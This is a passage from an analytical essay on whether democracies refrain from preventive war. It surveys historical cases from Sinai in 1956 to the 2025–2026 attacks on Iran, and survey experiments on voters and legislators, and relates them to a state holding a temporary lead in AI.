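Israel's leaders had other aims too. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) gives domestic causes as much weight as foreign ones. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had caused a severe economic crisis. Ben-Gurion, the bosses of the ruling Mapai party and the army then formed a "war coalition", whose members wanted different things but all expected a war to help. In this account, domestic politics pushed a democracy towards war. Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) describes a wider ambition to rearrange the regional order. Levy concludes that the preventive motive may have been necessary for the war, but that other conditions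 were also necessary.

### Osirak in 1981 and Iraq in 2003

The motive is much clearer in the case of Osirak, the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981. According to Silverstone, Israel feared the long-term consequences of a balance of power that included Iraqi nuclear weapons. Israel also had a practical reason to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material.

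Israel also held a general election three weeks after the raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that a Labour government would not attack, so he had a reason to act before the vote. He evidently did not expect voters to punish him severely for the raid, and his party won narrowly. One close election can't show whether the raid gained votes, but there is little sign of the domestic political damage that Schweller's theory leads us to expect.

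The criticism came from abroad, after the attack. The Reagan administration supported a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning Israel, and its ambassador compared the attack to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Margaret Thatcher condemned it too, as The National Interest's *Preventive Wars* recounts. Israel still bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. American officials had considered bombing it themselves. Bass's *A Surprise Out of Zion?* reports that Vice President Cheney favoured a strike, while the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the secretary of state opposed it. Regime type can't explain why two democracies made different choices about the same reactor, but distance might, since Israel was much closer to it.

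The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a full-scale war with an openly preventive motive. Silverstone explains that American officials worried that an Iraqi bomb would make any later war more damaging and leave Washington less free to use force in the Gulf. This was a smaller shift in power than Iraq overtaking the United States, which nobody expected. Officials were not sure that even this smaller shift was under way. President Bush said in October 2002 that the United States did not know how far Iraq had got but had to assume the worst, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued against waiting for proof.

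Unlike Israel's parliament in 1956, Congress had the chance to refuse the use of force, but it gave its approval, with 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House in favour. Silverstone read the debate to find out whether members objected to preventive war as such, and a sizable number did. Opponents most often cited the lack of an imminent threat. But nearly all who did so were liberals, and many other liberals voted for the war. Supporters, speaking a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, relied heavily on the danger that Iraq would give weapons to terrorists. Some members of Congress showed the restraint that Schweller describes, but they were a minority.

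Here too the preventive motive was mixed with others. *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* (Record 2004) describes the "war on terrorism" as a war to stop hostile states from getting weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist Robert Jervis points to the administration's belief that a democratic Iraq would encourage democracy across the Middle East. A government that wanted to remake Iraq might have found reasons to invade even without the fear of such weapons, though it would have had more trouble getting the votes.

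Whether these three attacks count against Schweller's argument depends on the definition of preventive war. The strict definition below follows the coding rules of *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, and the loose one counts any use of force meant partly to stop a rival from growing stronger.

| Attack | Strict definition | Levy's test: was the preventive motive the primary cause? | Loose definition |
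| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinai, 1956 | Excluded: Israel was not a great power | Doubtful, since other causes were also necessary | Counts |
| Osirak, 1981 | Excluded: too few deaths | Yes, but for a strike rather than a war | Counts |
| Iraq, 2003 | Excluded: Iraq was too weak | Probably, if fear of Iraqi weapons was sincere | Counts |

Of the three cases, the invasion of Iraq is the most relevant to a state whose technology makes every opponent weak, and neither voters nor the legislature prevented it.

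### Britain and France in the 1930s

The attacks that democracies considered and did not make are better evidence for restraint, provided that the leaders were tempted to attack. British leaders in 1936 may not have been tempted. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect appeasement to prevent a war. In their account, these leaders believed the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time German troops entered the Rhineland, and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade.

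If Britain expected its military position against Germany to improve, the opposite of the expectation that motivates preventive war, it would have had reason to wait under any form of government. A better test of whether regime type mattered would be 1933 or 1934, when German rearmament had barely begun. By 1936 the British mainly feared German bombers and the French feared the growing German army, so each had a military reason for caution.

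Domestic reluctance may still have mattered earlier. Baldwin's remark that voters would have rejected rearmament suggests that public opinion left Britain weak, which then made an attack unattractive. A record of the 1936 decision would list only the military doubt, although part of its cause was domestic. The same problem arises with the United States after 1945.

Silverstone adds that British leaders feared even a successful attack would not solve their problem, because it would leave an unstable settlement that people regarded as illegitimate. In the Carnegie Council talk *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he argues more generally that preventive attacks usually produce hostility and a desire for revenge, and so create the danger that the attacker wanted to escape. This argument is not strictly military, and a leader could accept it without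 any moral objection to striking first. It would have less force for a state that expected to disarm its rival permanently.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would end. That monopoly is the closest precedent for a brief lead in AI. The Soviet Union was a hostile dictatorship with a large army, and by spring 1946 most Americans were telling pollsters that it wanted to rule the world.

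Some American officials made a case for preventive attack. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried. Within months of the end of the war, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended a nuclear strike if Soviet industry and science advanced far enough to support an eventual attack on the United States, or if the Soviet Union became able to defend itself against an American attack. These conditions were so broad that almost any Soviet recovery from the war could have met them.

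Some people outside the government made a moral case for attacking, while others objected on moral grounds. The writer James Burnham argued that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that saved lives was a duty, because a longer and bloodier war would be no more moral. Bertrand Russell thought that a war fought while only the United States had the bomb would be far less destructive than a later one in which both sides had it. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the bomb project, was among the first civilians to advocate preventive war.

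The United States was poorly equipped for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. In April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that not one bomb was ready for immediate use. In July there were 13. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the defence secretary and the air force chief of staff recommended that Truman consider a war plan called BROILER, which was meant to destroy half of Soviet industry and was expected to cause some seven million Soviet casualties. The plan required about 100 bombs, but the United States had 50, and 32 aircraft able to carry them.

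Even with more atomic bombs, the United States might not have won a war with the Soviet Union. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe. Silverstone therefore concludes that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" in these years.

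But the shortage of bombs and trained crews was partly a choice. Truman worked hard on a plan for international control of atomic weapons, including American ones, and never ordered a crash programme to make preventive war possible. A government that badly wanted the option would have built more bombs and trained more crews. This is some evidence of restraint, but Silverstone, drawing on the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, gives another explanation, which is that Truman believed the United States would stay decisively superior for years.

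American intelligence encouraged that belief. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Truman did not know he was in the last year of the monopoly, so he never had to decide what to do in it. A government with an AI lead could make the same mistake, and its restraint would then be due more to bad forecasting than to voters or principles.

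The American nuclear monopoly is weakest as a precedent for AI on the time needed to turn a technical lead into usable force. The United States had to produce plutonium, build bombs and train bomber crews, which took longer than the monopoly lasted. A government with much better AI than its rivals might also need new factories and weapons, and the comparison would then be close. If it could disable a rival's computers with software it already had, it would soon face the temptation to attack preventively, which Truman mostly escaped.

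### The debates of 1950 to 1954

The Soviet test ended the monopoly just as American superiority was becoming usable. By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs, and American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20. They also knew the advantage would not last. NSC-68, the strategy paper that officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, named mid-1954 as the critical date, when the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs and could deliver half of them to American targets.

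The paper nevertheless rejected preventive war on largely moral grounds. It said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that peaceful means had run out. But the paper predicted that the public would probably rally behind the war, so punishment at the next election was not the main worry.

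NSC-68's moral objection to preventive war is stronger evidence for a norm than any speech, because the document was secret and its drafters had no public to impress. However, they also judged that an atomic attack alone would not make Moscow surrender. Both were reasons not to attack, so we can't tell from the document whether the moral objection would have been enough by itself.

The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 revived the idea of preventive war. Defence Secretary Louis Johnson argued for it in private but avoided doing so in public. In August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, openly called for it, and General Anderson was dismissed from the Air War College within days of his own remarks on the subject. George Marshall, who succeeded Johnson, thought the moral advantage of not attacking was worth more than any military gain.

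Norms clearly affected what officials could say. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among postwar American planners, who were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. Such a norm makes it harder to build support for an attack, but it offers less protection when a small group can decide and act without persuading anyone else.

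The public firmly opposed preventive war. Several weeks into the Korean War, 15% of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79% did not. In August 1954 Gallup tested the preventive argument directly by asking whether the country should attack "while we still have the advantage" in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76% disagreed. In October, 64% said a major war was bound to come sooner or later. If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least 40% of Americans expected a major war and still rejected starting one (76 + 64 − 100).

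The polls found strong opposition to a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but pollsters didn't ask why people objected. Respondents may have thought it wrong to attack, hoped the war they expected would never come, or feared Soviet bombs. Silverstone doesn't consider the early Cold War a fair test of democracy's effect because the attack would have been nuclear, and a public that refused to kill millions of civilians might still accept a less terrible preventive war.

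President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, had fewer moral objections to preventive war in private than Truman had expressed in public. He feared that an endless arms race would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. He wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that, in that case, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. When Churchill raised the idea of acting before the Soviet Union caught up, Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered", by Churchill's account. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, adding that he had raised the question before and had not been joking.

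Two months later Eisenhower told a press conference that he wouldn't seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war. Someone who had only this public statement would conclude that he firmly opposed it on principle.

By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had rejected preventive war for three reasons, none of them moral. The United States could no longer prevent a Soviet counterattack, which would kill millions of Americans. He could not see what anyone would do with the world after winning such a war. And Congress could not debate and vote on a declaration of war in secret, so the attack would lose its surprise. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that the first kind of doubt was general, and that no American president who actually faced the prospect of nuclear war thought dominance achievable or safe.

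The point about Congress is close to Kennan's. It applies only if the president believes that the legislature must vote first and that the attack needs surprise. Dulles objected on moral grounds, writing that no man should claim the power to decide that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people. But the president made the decision, and his reasons were mostly practical.

### Cuba, China and North Korea

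Moral argument had a more visible effect in October 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers debated bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His brother Robert called a surprise attack "Pearl Harbor in reverse". History News Network credits this argument with moving the group from an airstrike to a blockade. It surely helped, but the air force had also told the president that it couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Advisers who doubted that the strike would work could therefore agree on the blockade with those who disliked the strike on principle.

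In June 1963 Kennedy declared that the United States would never start a war. In *Tailors to the Emperor*, Bacevich contrasts this pledge with George W. Bush's later doctrine. But the next month Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it, and Khrushchev showed no interest.

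The Johnson administration took up the question again in September 1964, when China was close to its first nuclear test, which took place on 16 October. The president and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone for the time being, but were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. State Department planners had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was presenting himself as the safer choice on war. That may have influenced the decision, but officials seem to have held back mainly because they expected the shift in power to be small.

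In 1994 the United States considered destroying the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, whose spent fuel could supply plutonium for bombs. Defence Secretary William Perry believed a strike would destroy the reactor but might start a war on the peninsula. American commanders estimated that the first three months of such a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and negotiations led to an agreement in October to freeze North Korea's nuclear programme.

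The military danger was enough reason for Perry to reject a strike on North Korea in 1994. Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) finds no sign that a norm against preventive war figured in the Clinton administration's deliberations. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which could not threaten losses on anything like the same scale.

### How much work did the norm do?

In *Preventive War and American Democracy*, Silverstone argues that the norm against preventive war decisively restrained the United States in the early Cold War but had disappeared by the 1990s. He was more cautious in his 2003 paper, where he doubted whether the years of American nuclear monopoly had tested the norm at all. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) that preventive thinking was common among American leaders long before George W. Bush,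 so the Bush doctrine was less of a break with tradition than critics supposed.

Silverstone and Trachtenberg disagree less about the documents than it may appear. Silverstone takes several of the most striking Eisenhower quotations from Trachtenberg's earlier work on 1949 to 1954. According to Silverstone, that work attributed the decision not to attack to both practical doubts and moral opposition. Frequent talk of preventive war is also compatible with a norm against it, since a norm restrains only people who are tempted to break it.

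Preventive thinking again looks more or less common depending on the definition. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon released, discusses the historian John Gaddis's view that Americans have often gone to war when threats loomed, but objects that some of his examples had other purposes. The move into Florida dealt with a territory that had no working government, and the Spanish-American War was closer to a humanitarian intervention. Neither was an attempt to stop a foreign power's military growth.

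To show that the norm was decisive, we would need a case in which leaders wanted to attack, expected to succeed with bearable losses, and refrained because they thought it was wrong. Before 1949 the United States lacked the means to attack, and by 1954 the expected losses had become unbearable. The closest case is the period from 1950 to 1952, when officials also stated the moral objection most plainly. Trachtenberg's evidence makes it unlikely that the norm kept presidents and generals from thinking about preventive war, but the norm probably did raise the standard of proof for proposing one, given Silverstone's evidence. It is still uncertain whether the norm stopped an attack that would otherwise have happened.

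In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, Levy (2008) concluded that democracies sometimes adopt preventive strategies, though they may well do so less readily than other states. The case records support the first claim better than the second. Some democratic leaders in the records gave moral reasons for holding back, but hardly any held back for those reasons alone. The records also lack a comparison with dictators who had equally poor chances of success.

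Levy also observes that American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a primary argument for war in 1991 and even more in 2003. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that Americans would support bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. After September 2001 they were both angry and frightened. In 2003 the administration made the preventive argument the centre of its case for invading Iraq. If it had expected voters to find preventive war repugnant, it would have stressed some other reason.

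## Survey experiments on voters and legislators

Before the invasion of Iraq, Americans heard the preventive argument together with claims about terrorism, from a president many of them already trusted, so we can't tell from that episode how much the argument itself persuaded them. A survey experiment can separate such influences. Researchers write a short description of a crisis, vary one feature of it, and randomly assign each respondent a version to read. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the researchers can attribute a difference in support for war to that feature.

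These experiments work only if changing the description of a country's regime doesn't also change what respondents assume about the country in other ways. Respondents who read only that a country is a democracy may picture a rich Western ally, and some of their reluctance to attack it would then be reluctance to attack an ally. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating in every version whether the country is an ally and how strong it is. They can also ask respondents about traits that the wording should not affect, such as the country's main religion, and check whether the groups' answers differ.

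### Striking a nuclear programme

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a survey experiment in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a country that would soon have its first nuclear weapon and had refused to stop developing it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They were then asked whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. This would be a limited preventive strike, since the country was not about to attack anyone.

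In both countries, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy. In Britain it fell from about a third of respondents to about a fifth.

Tomz and Weeks also asked respondents what they expected to happen and whether they thought a strike would be morally wrong. People who read about a democracy saw it as less of a threat and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. They did not expect the strike to bring much heavier losses or to be much more likely to fail. These results count against the view that voters resist war only because they would bear the losses, and they support Schweller's claim that moral feeling matters too.

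The evidence that moral objections explain the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because moral objections, unlike the regime respondents read about, were not randomly assigned. Someone who disliked the idea of a strike for another reason may have called it immoral afterwards.

If the explanation is right, voters' moral objections are weakest when the rival is authoritarian, which is when Schweller's theory depends most on strong objections. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings about governments suggest a similar pattern.

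Still, about two thirds of the British respondents did not support a strike even on a non-democracy. Their reluctance may have had little to do with the strike being preventive. Tomz and Weeks varied the target's form of government but did not compare a preventive strike with a preemptive one, so many of these respondents might have been just as unwilling to strike an enemy about to attack.

Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *What Do Americans Really Think about Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?*, asked Americans about a preventive attack on a country that already had nuclear weapons. Most did not want one, but over a third approved of a strike across the different versions of the survey, and their support barely changed when they read information that most security experts would expect to reduce it.

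Support from a third of the public may be enough for a president to order a strike. If most of those people belonged to the president's own party, the president could keep the support needed to win the next primary election. The steadiness of this group is also evidence against the idea that a better-informed public would be more restrained.

### Civilian deaths and the nuclear taboo

Some of the American opposition to preventive war in the 1950s may have come from horror at killing millions of civilians. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) provides some evidence on how much the prospect of such deaths deters Americans today.

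Respondents read about an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States faced a situation like the one it faced against Japan in 1945. It could invade, at the loss of many American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to force Iran to surrender. Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60% of respondents supported killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon rather than losing 20,000 American soldiers in a ground attack. A majority still preferred protecting the soldiers when the bomb would kill millions.

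According to Stanford News (2017), the results show little support for the idea of a "nuclear taboo", a deep public feeling that nobody should use nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use during a war (quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*).

In the experiment's imaginary war, Iran had attacked American forces first, and respondents had to choose between two ways of ending the war. Those who approved of the bomb were therefore not approving of an unprovoked attack. The experiment is much better evidence about how a war might escalate than about whether voters would let a president begin one.

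The 2017 survey casts some doubt on the idea that Americans opposed preventive war in Gallup's 1954 poll because it would kill civilians. If they cared as little about enemy civilians as the 2017 respondents did, their main objection was probably something else. But the surveys are more than sixty years apart, and Americans in 1954 may have had different values.

### Do legislators follow the public?

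Voters who oppose a preventive war can stop it only if politicians care what voters think. Real decisions make it hard to tell whether they do, because politicians influence public opinion as well as respond to it. When legislators and the public both support a war, either group may have persuaded the other, or both may have reacted to the same alarming news.

*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo 2019) avoided this problem by experimenting on current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. The members read a scenario in which ten armed terrorists had come out of a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to attack a town and take hostages. Israeli soldiers had caught some, and others had escaped. The government was deciding whether to send special forces and aircraft against the terrorists' bases in Lebanon, and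 the security establishment was divided.

Roughly half the members read that more than 75% of voters supported the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it. The others read that more than 75% opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating against it. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it.

According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers found contact details for 288 people who had served in the Knesset since 1996, and 87 of them responded. That is a good response rate for such an eminent group, and 43% of the respondents had been ministers or deputy ministers. But each half of the experiment had only about 43 people.

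With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, and opinion close to evenly split, the standard error of the difference in support is

√(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂).

A difference has to be about 1.96 times this size before researchers can distinguish it from chance at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 6 percentage points for two groups of 500 voters, and about 21 points for groups of 43 and 44 legislators. An experiment this small can therefore detect only large effects, and it will tend to overstate the size of those it detects. The Knesset result is good evidence that public opinion influences legislators, but it is a poor estimate of how much. The sample also leaned left. Members of left-wing parties made up 40% of the sample, compared with 26% of everyone who had served in the period, and members of religious parties made up 4%, compared with 17%.

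The legislators expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage. Tomz and colleagues asked them about a government that went to war against the public's wishes and about one that refused a war the public wanted. The legislators rated how likely each government was to drop in the polls, struggle to pass its other policies, lose seats or fall. If the public wanted a preventive war, the prospect of such damage could therefore push reluctant legislators towards it, rather than restrain them.

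Voters can also influence policy by choosing who gets elected. Tomz and colleagues showed Israelis pairs of imaginary parties, and Americans pairs of imaginary candidates, whose policies and personal traits varied at random. In both countries security policy influenced people's choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience. This weakens the common objection that voters don't care enough about foreign policy to reward or punish politicians for it. But this influence is slow, since electing a cautious government cannot affect an attack that has already taken place.

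*Atomic Responsiveness* (2025) extends the Knesset result to the decision to use nuclear weapons and to other countries. British parliamentarians and American and British government employees read scenarios in which public support for a nuclear strike varied. High support made them noticeably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had none, but it had less effect on their willingness to endorse retaliation. Public backing also made nuclear threats by other countries seem more credible to them, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

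A preventive attack resembles first use more than retaliation, since the attacker can choose to do nothing. Public opinion may therefore matter more for preventive attacks than it did in the Knesset experiment, where terrorists had already crossed the border. The officials in that experiment also knew that nobody would die as a result of their answers, which a prime minister deciding whether to attack could not assume.

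In both experiments, the researchers told politicians what the public thought. Outside an experiment, politicians have to guess, and comparisons of American foreign policy leaders with the general public have found that the leaders systematically misjudge what ordinary people want. Guessing is harder when a government plans a surprise attack, because it cannot commission a poll on the attack without revealing it. Legislators would then respond to what they think voters would say. A president who was sure the public would rally behind the attack could feel no domestic pressure, even if most people would have opposed it.

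### Approval by the UN, allies and lawyers

People who do not trust a president's judgement about a distant threat might trust a group of other governments. Grieco, Gelpi, Reifler and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, found that Americans were more willing to support a proposed use of force when an international institution such as the UN Security Council or NATO endorsed it. They argue that voters know little about most crises and treat the endorsement as a second opinion on whether the president is right. The endorsement therefore matters most to people who have little confidence in the president or who value international institutions for their own sake.

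Voters may also think that a war without UN approval is illegitimate, or they may want allies to share the burden. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) describes a way to separate these explanations from the informational one, using an experiment on foreign policy elites. If approval works mainly by providing information, it should influence elites less than the public, because elites already know more about foreign affairs. If people want approval for its legitimacy or for practical help, elites have no obvious reason to care less.

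Why voters value Security Council approval matters for preventive war. A government that expects a threat years from now needs voters to believe a forecast, and a second opinion is more useful for judging a forecast than an attack they have already seen. A refusal by the Security Council should therefore reduce support for preventive wars more than for other wars. But once voters are convinced that the threat is real, they no longer need the second opinion, and only those who care about legitimacy or burden-sharing would still object.

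In experiments in Brazil and China, UN approval changed support for using force more than the target's regime type did. Once Chinese respondents knew whether the UN approved, they did not seem to distinguish between democratic and authoritarian targets. Citizens of an authoritarian state therefore also appear to care about UN approval, although the Chinese government may have less to fear from their opinions than a democratic government would.

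Leaders have some control over whether voters hear a refusal, because they can choose which institution to ask, or ask none. In an experiment, the researchers give respondents the UN's answer. A government planning a surprise attack to disable a rival's computers would not ask the Security Council first, so voters would have no refusal to consider until the attack was over.

Legal arguments may even backfire with the public. Official investigations of controversial wartime events increasingly examine whether soldiers broke the law. Krebs (2020) tested the effect of presenting such events in legal terms in a 2017 experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 Jewish Israelis. The legal framing triggered anger and denial and did not bring people closer to agreement about what had happened.

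Krebs's respondents were judging their own side's past conduct in a long conflict, and people might be more open to a legal objection before their soldiers had acted. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a finding of illegality after a preventive attack would do a government much further political damage at home, because voters who supported the attack may take the finding as an insult to their country. If law does restrain governments, it may do so mostly through officials who refuse to carry out an unlawful plan, an effect these experiments don't measure.

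### Do voters punish a broken promise?

A government with a temporary lead might promise not to exploit it, and rivals might believe the promise if breaking it would bring political punishment at home. Political scientists call this punishment audience costs. Most experiments on the subject study a leader who threatens to use force and then backs down. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) examines the reverse case, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. If voters care about consistency between words and deeds, they should punish both leaders.

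The experiment found that Americans disapproved more of a president who broke a promise to stay out, and a later experiment by Quek (2017) had a similar result. But Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the earlier American experiment and did not get the same result. A government that wanted to reassure a rival could hardly rely on an effect that appears in some surveys but not in other, similar ones.

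Voters may also be punishing apparent incompetence rather than inconsistency. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that respondents who read about a leader backing down begin to doubt the leader's competence. In the experiment it reports, these doubts accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The size of the penalty also depended on what the researchers told respondents about the crisis.

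If voters care mainly about competence, a leader who broke a promise of restraint and then won quickly would have little to fear from them, because the attack would make the leader look effective as well as inconsistent.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied damage to a country's reputation abroad instead. American respondents read about hypothetical military build-ups by China and Japan. When one of these countries broke a commitment to peace, respondents trusted its future commitments less, and trust fell more for China, the rival, than for Japan. Patell and Guest cite this experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible.

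In Takei's experiment, the people who punished a country for breaking its word were from other countries, so the result isn't evidence that American voters would punish an American president for breaking a promise to China. It suggests instead that the United States would lose credibility with other countries, which is a serious loss for any government without a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think even a state with such an advantage might regret ruling as a tyrant when it could have been admired, though they doubt this regret would be enough on its own.

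### From a scenario to a real war

Respondents in these experiments have to accept the researchers' premise, for example that a country will soon have a nuclear weapon. Real voters cannot be certain of such claims, as the case of Iraq showed. Doubt could make them more cautious than survey respondents, but it could also make them easier to frighten, since the government controls much of the information and nobody can check the rest.

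A president who wanted a preventive war would also avoid calling it one, and can make the attack sound like self-defence by describing the threat as close and certain. Experiments could measure how much this raises support by describing the same attack in different words, but a paragraph in a survey is a poor substitute for a president's months-long campaign for war, which opponents would contest.

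Public support also depends on the alternative that leaders present. Research on attitudes to nuclear weapons has found that people who are appalled by a strike that would kill thousands may accept it if the alternative is an attack that would kill millions. The case for preventive war always includes such a comparison, because its supporters say that a later war would be worse. The voters who find killing most repugnant could therefore be open to persuasion if they believe that forecast.

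Support also tends to rise once the fighting starts. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War* polls, 53% of Jewish Israelis supported joining an American attack on Iran just before the 2026 war, and 93% supported the operation on 2–3 March, though the two questions were different. An experiment that measures support for an attack a government is still considering may poorly predict the punishment a leader would face a week into the war, which is what a leader deciding whether to attack will care about.

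### What people in nine countries think of military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The survey was not an experiment, so it shows which attitudes go together but not whether one causes another.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The two mildest were analysing satellite images to find supply routes and recommending safe ways to evacuate. The middle three were disrupting enemy communications with drones, selecting possible targets for air strikes, and suggesting attacks during combat. The most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

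People were broadly willing to accept military AI. They were less comfortable with lethal uses than with non-lethal ones in every country, and least comfortable with the fully automatic system. Its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how support across all six uses varied with people's other beliefs, holding age, gender, education and the rest of the beliefs constant.

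| Belief, on a seven-point scale | Change in support for each extra point |
| --- | --- |
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is often necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is dangerous to society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines must never decide over life and death | −0.01 |

The moral objection to "killer robots" had almost no relation to support for military AI in general, but it reduced support for the fully automatic lethal system. People seem to apply the principle mainly to the case it was made for. Tomz and Weeks found a similar pattern with nuclear programmes, where moral objections depended heavily on who the target was.

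Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who worry about AI would oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. They may think that a powerful technology is too important to leave to other countries' armies, or they may just expect AI to matter a great deal, for good and ill. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. If the first one is, public fear of AI would not necessarily restrain a government that wanted to attack a rival, and a leader could use that fear to argue for attacking.

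Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. Respondents in China and Taiwan were somewhat more favourable than Europeans, though Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously because their government punishes some opinions. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that if democracies do use military AI with more restraint than China, it will be mainly because their leaders have to listen to the public, and only slightly because the public thinks differently.

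Jungherr and colleagues asked how armed forces should use AI, not whether to attack a rival that is developing it. The experiments on nuclear programmes are a closer but imperfect guide to the second question. Respondents know what a nuclear bomb does and can see why a country's first one is a turning point. An AI programme has no such obvious turning point, so voters might find the threat harder to see. They might also find it easier to see the harm an attack would do, because the same data centres may run hospital software and help schoolchildren with their homework.

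The state that leads in AI would also have to explain why it was attacking a rival that was behind. In the nuclear scenarios the target is about to get a weapon that could destroy cities, while here the attacker would already have the more dangerous technology and would be trying to keep it to itself. Voters might well find that a less convincing reason to attack.

A cyberattack that wiped a rival's AI models and killed nobody would be easier to defend than an air strike because it would avoid many of the moral objections. It would also avoid the automatic killing that people in all nine countries liked least. If the rival were also authoritarian, Tomz and Weeks's results suggest that voters would object even less.

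## The war on Iran, 2025 to 2026

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 come close to the scenario in Tomz and Weeks's survey. Two democracies struck an authoritarian state that they said must never have a nuclear weapon. Unlike in the survey, voters had to live with the results, and legislators and allies had months to object.

### How the war began

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites. The United States joined in by bombing nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. The Pentagon estimated that these strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, as Kelanic reports in *A security dilemma made worse* (2026).

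Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli aircraft again struck targets across Iran, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Iranian officials had met in Geneva two days earlier to negotiate over what was left of Iran's nuclear programme, while the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab countries that host them. It also attacked merchant ships, which stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

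President Trump had expected the war to last four to six weeks. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. In June they agreed to reopen the strait and lift the blockade. That deal collapsed after about three weeks, and the United States resumed bombing in July.

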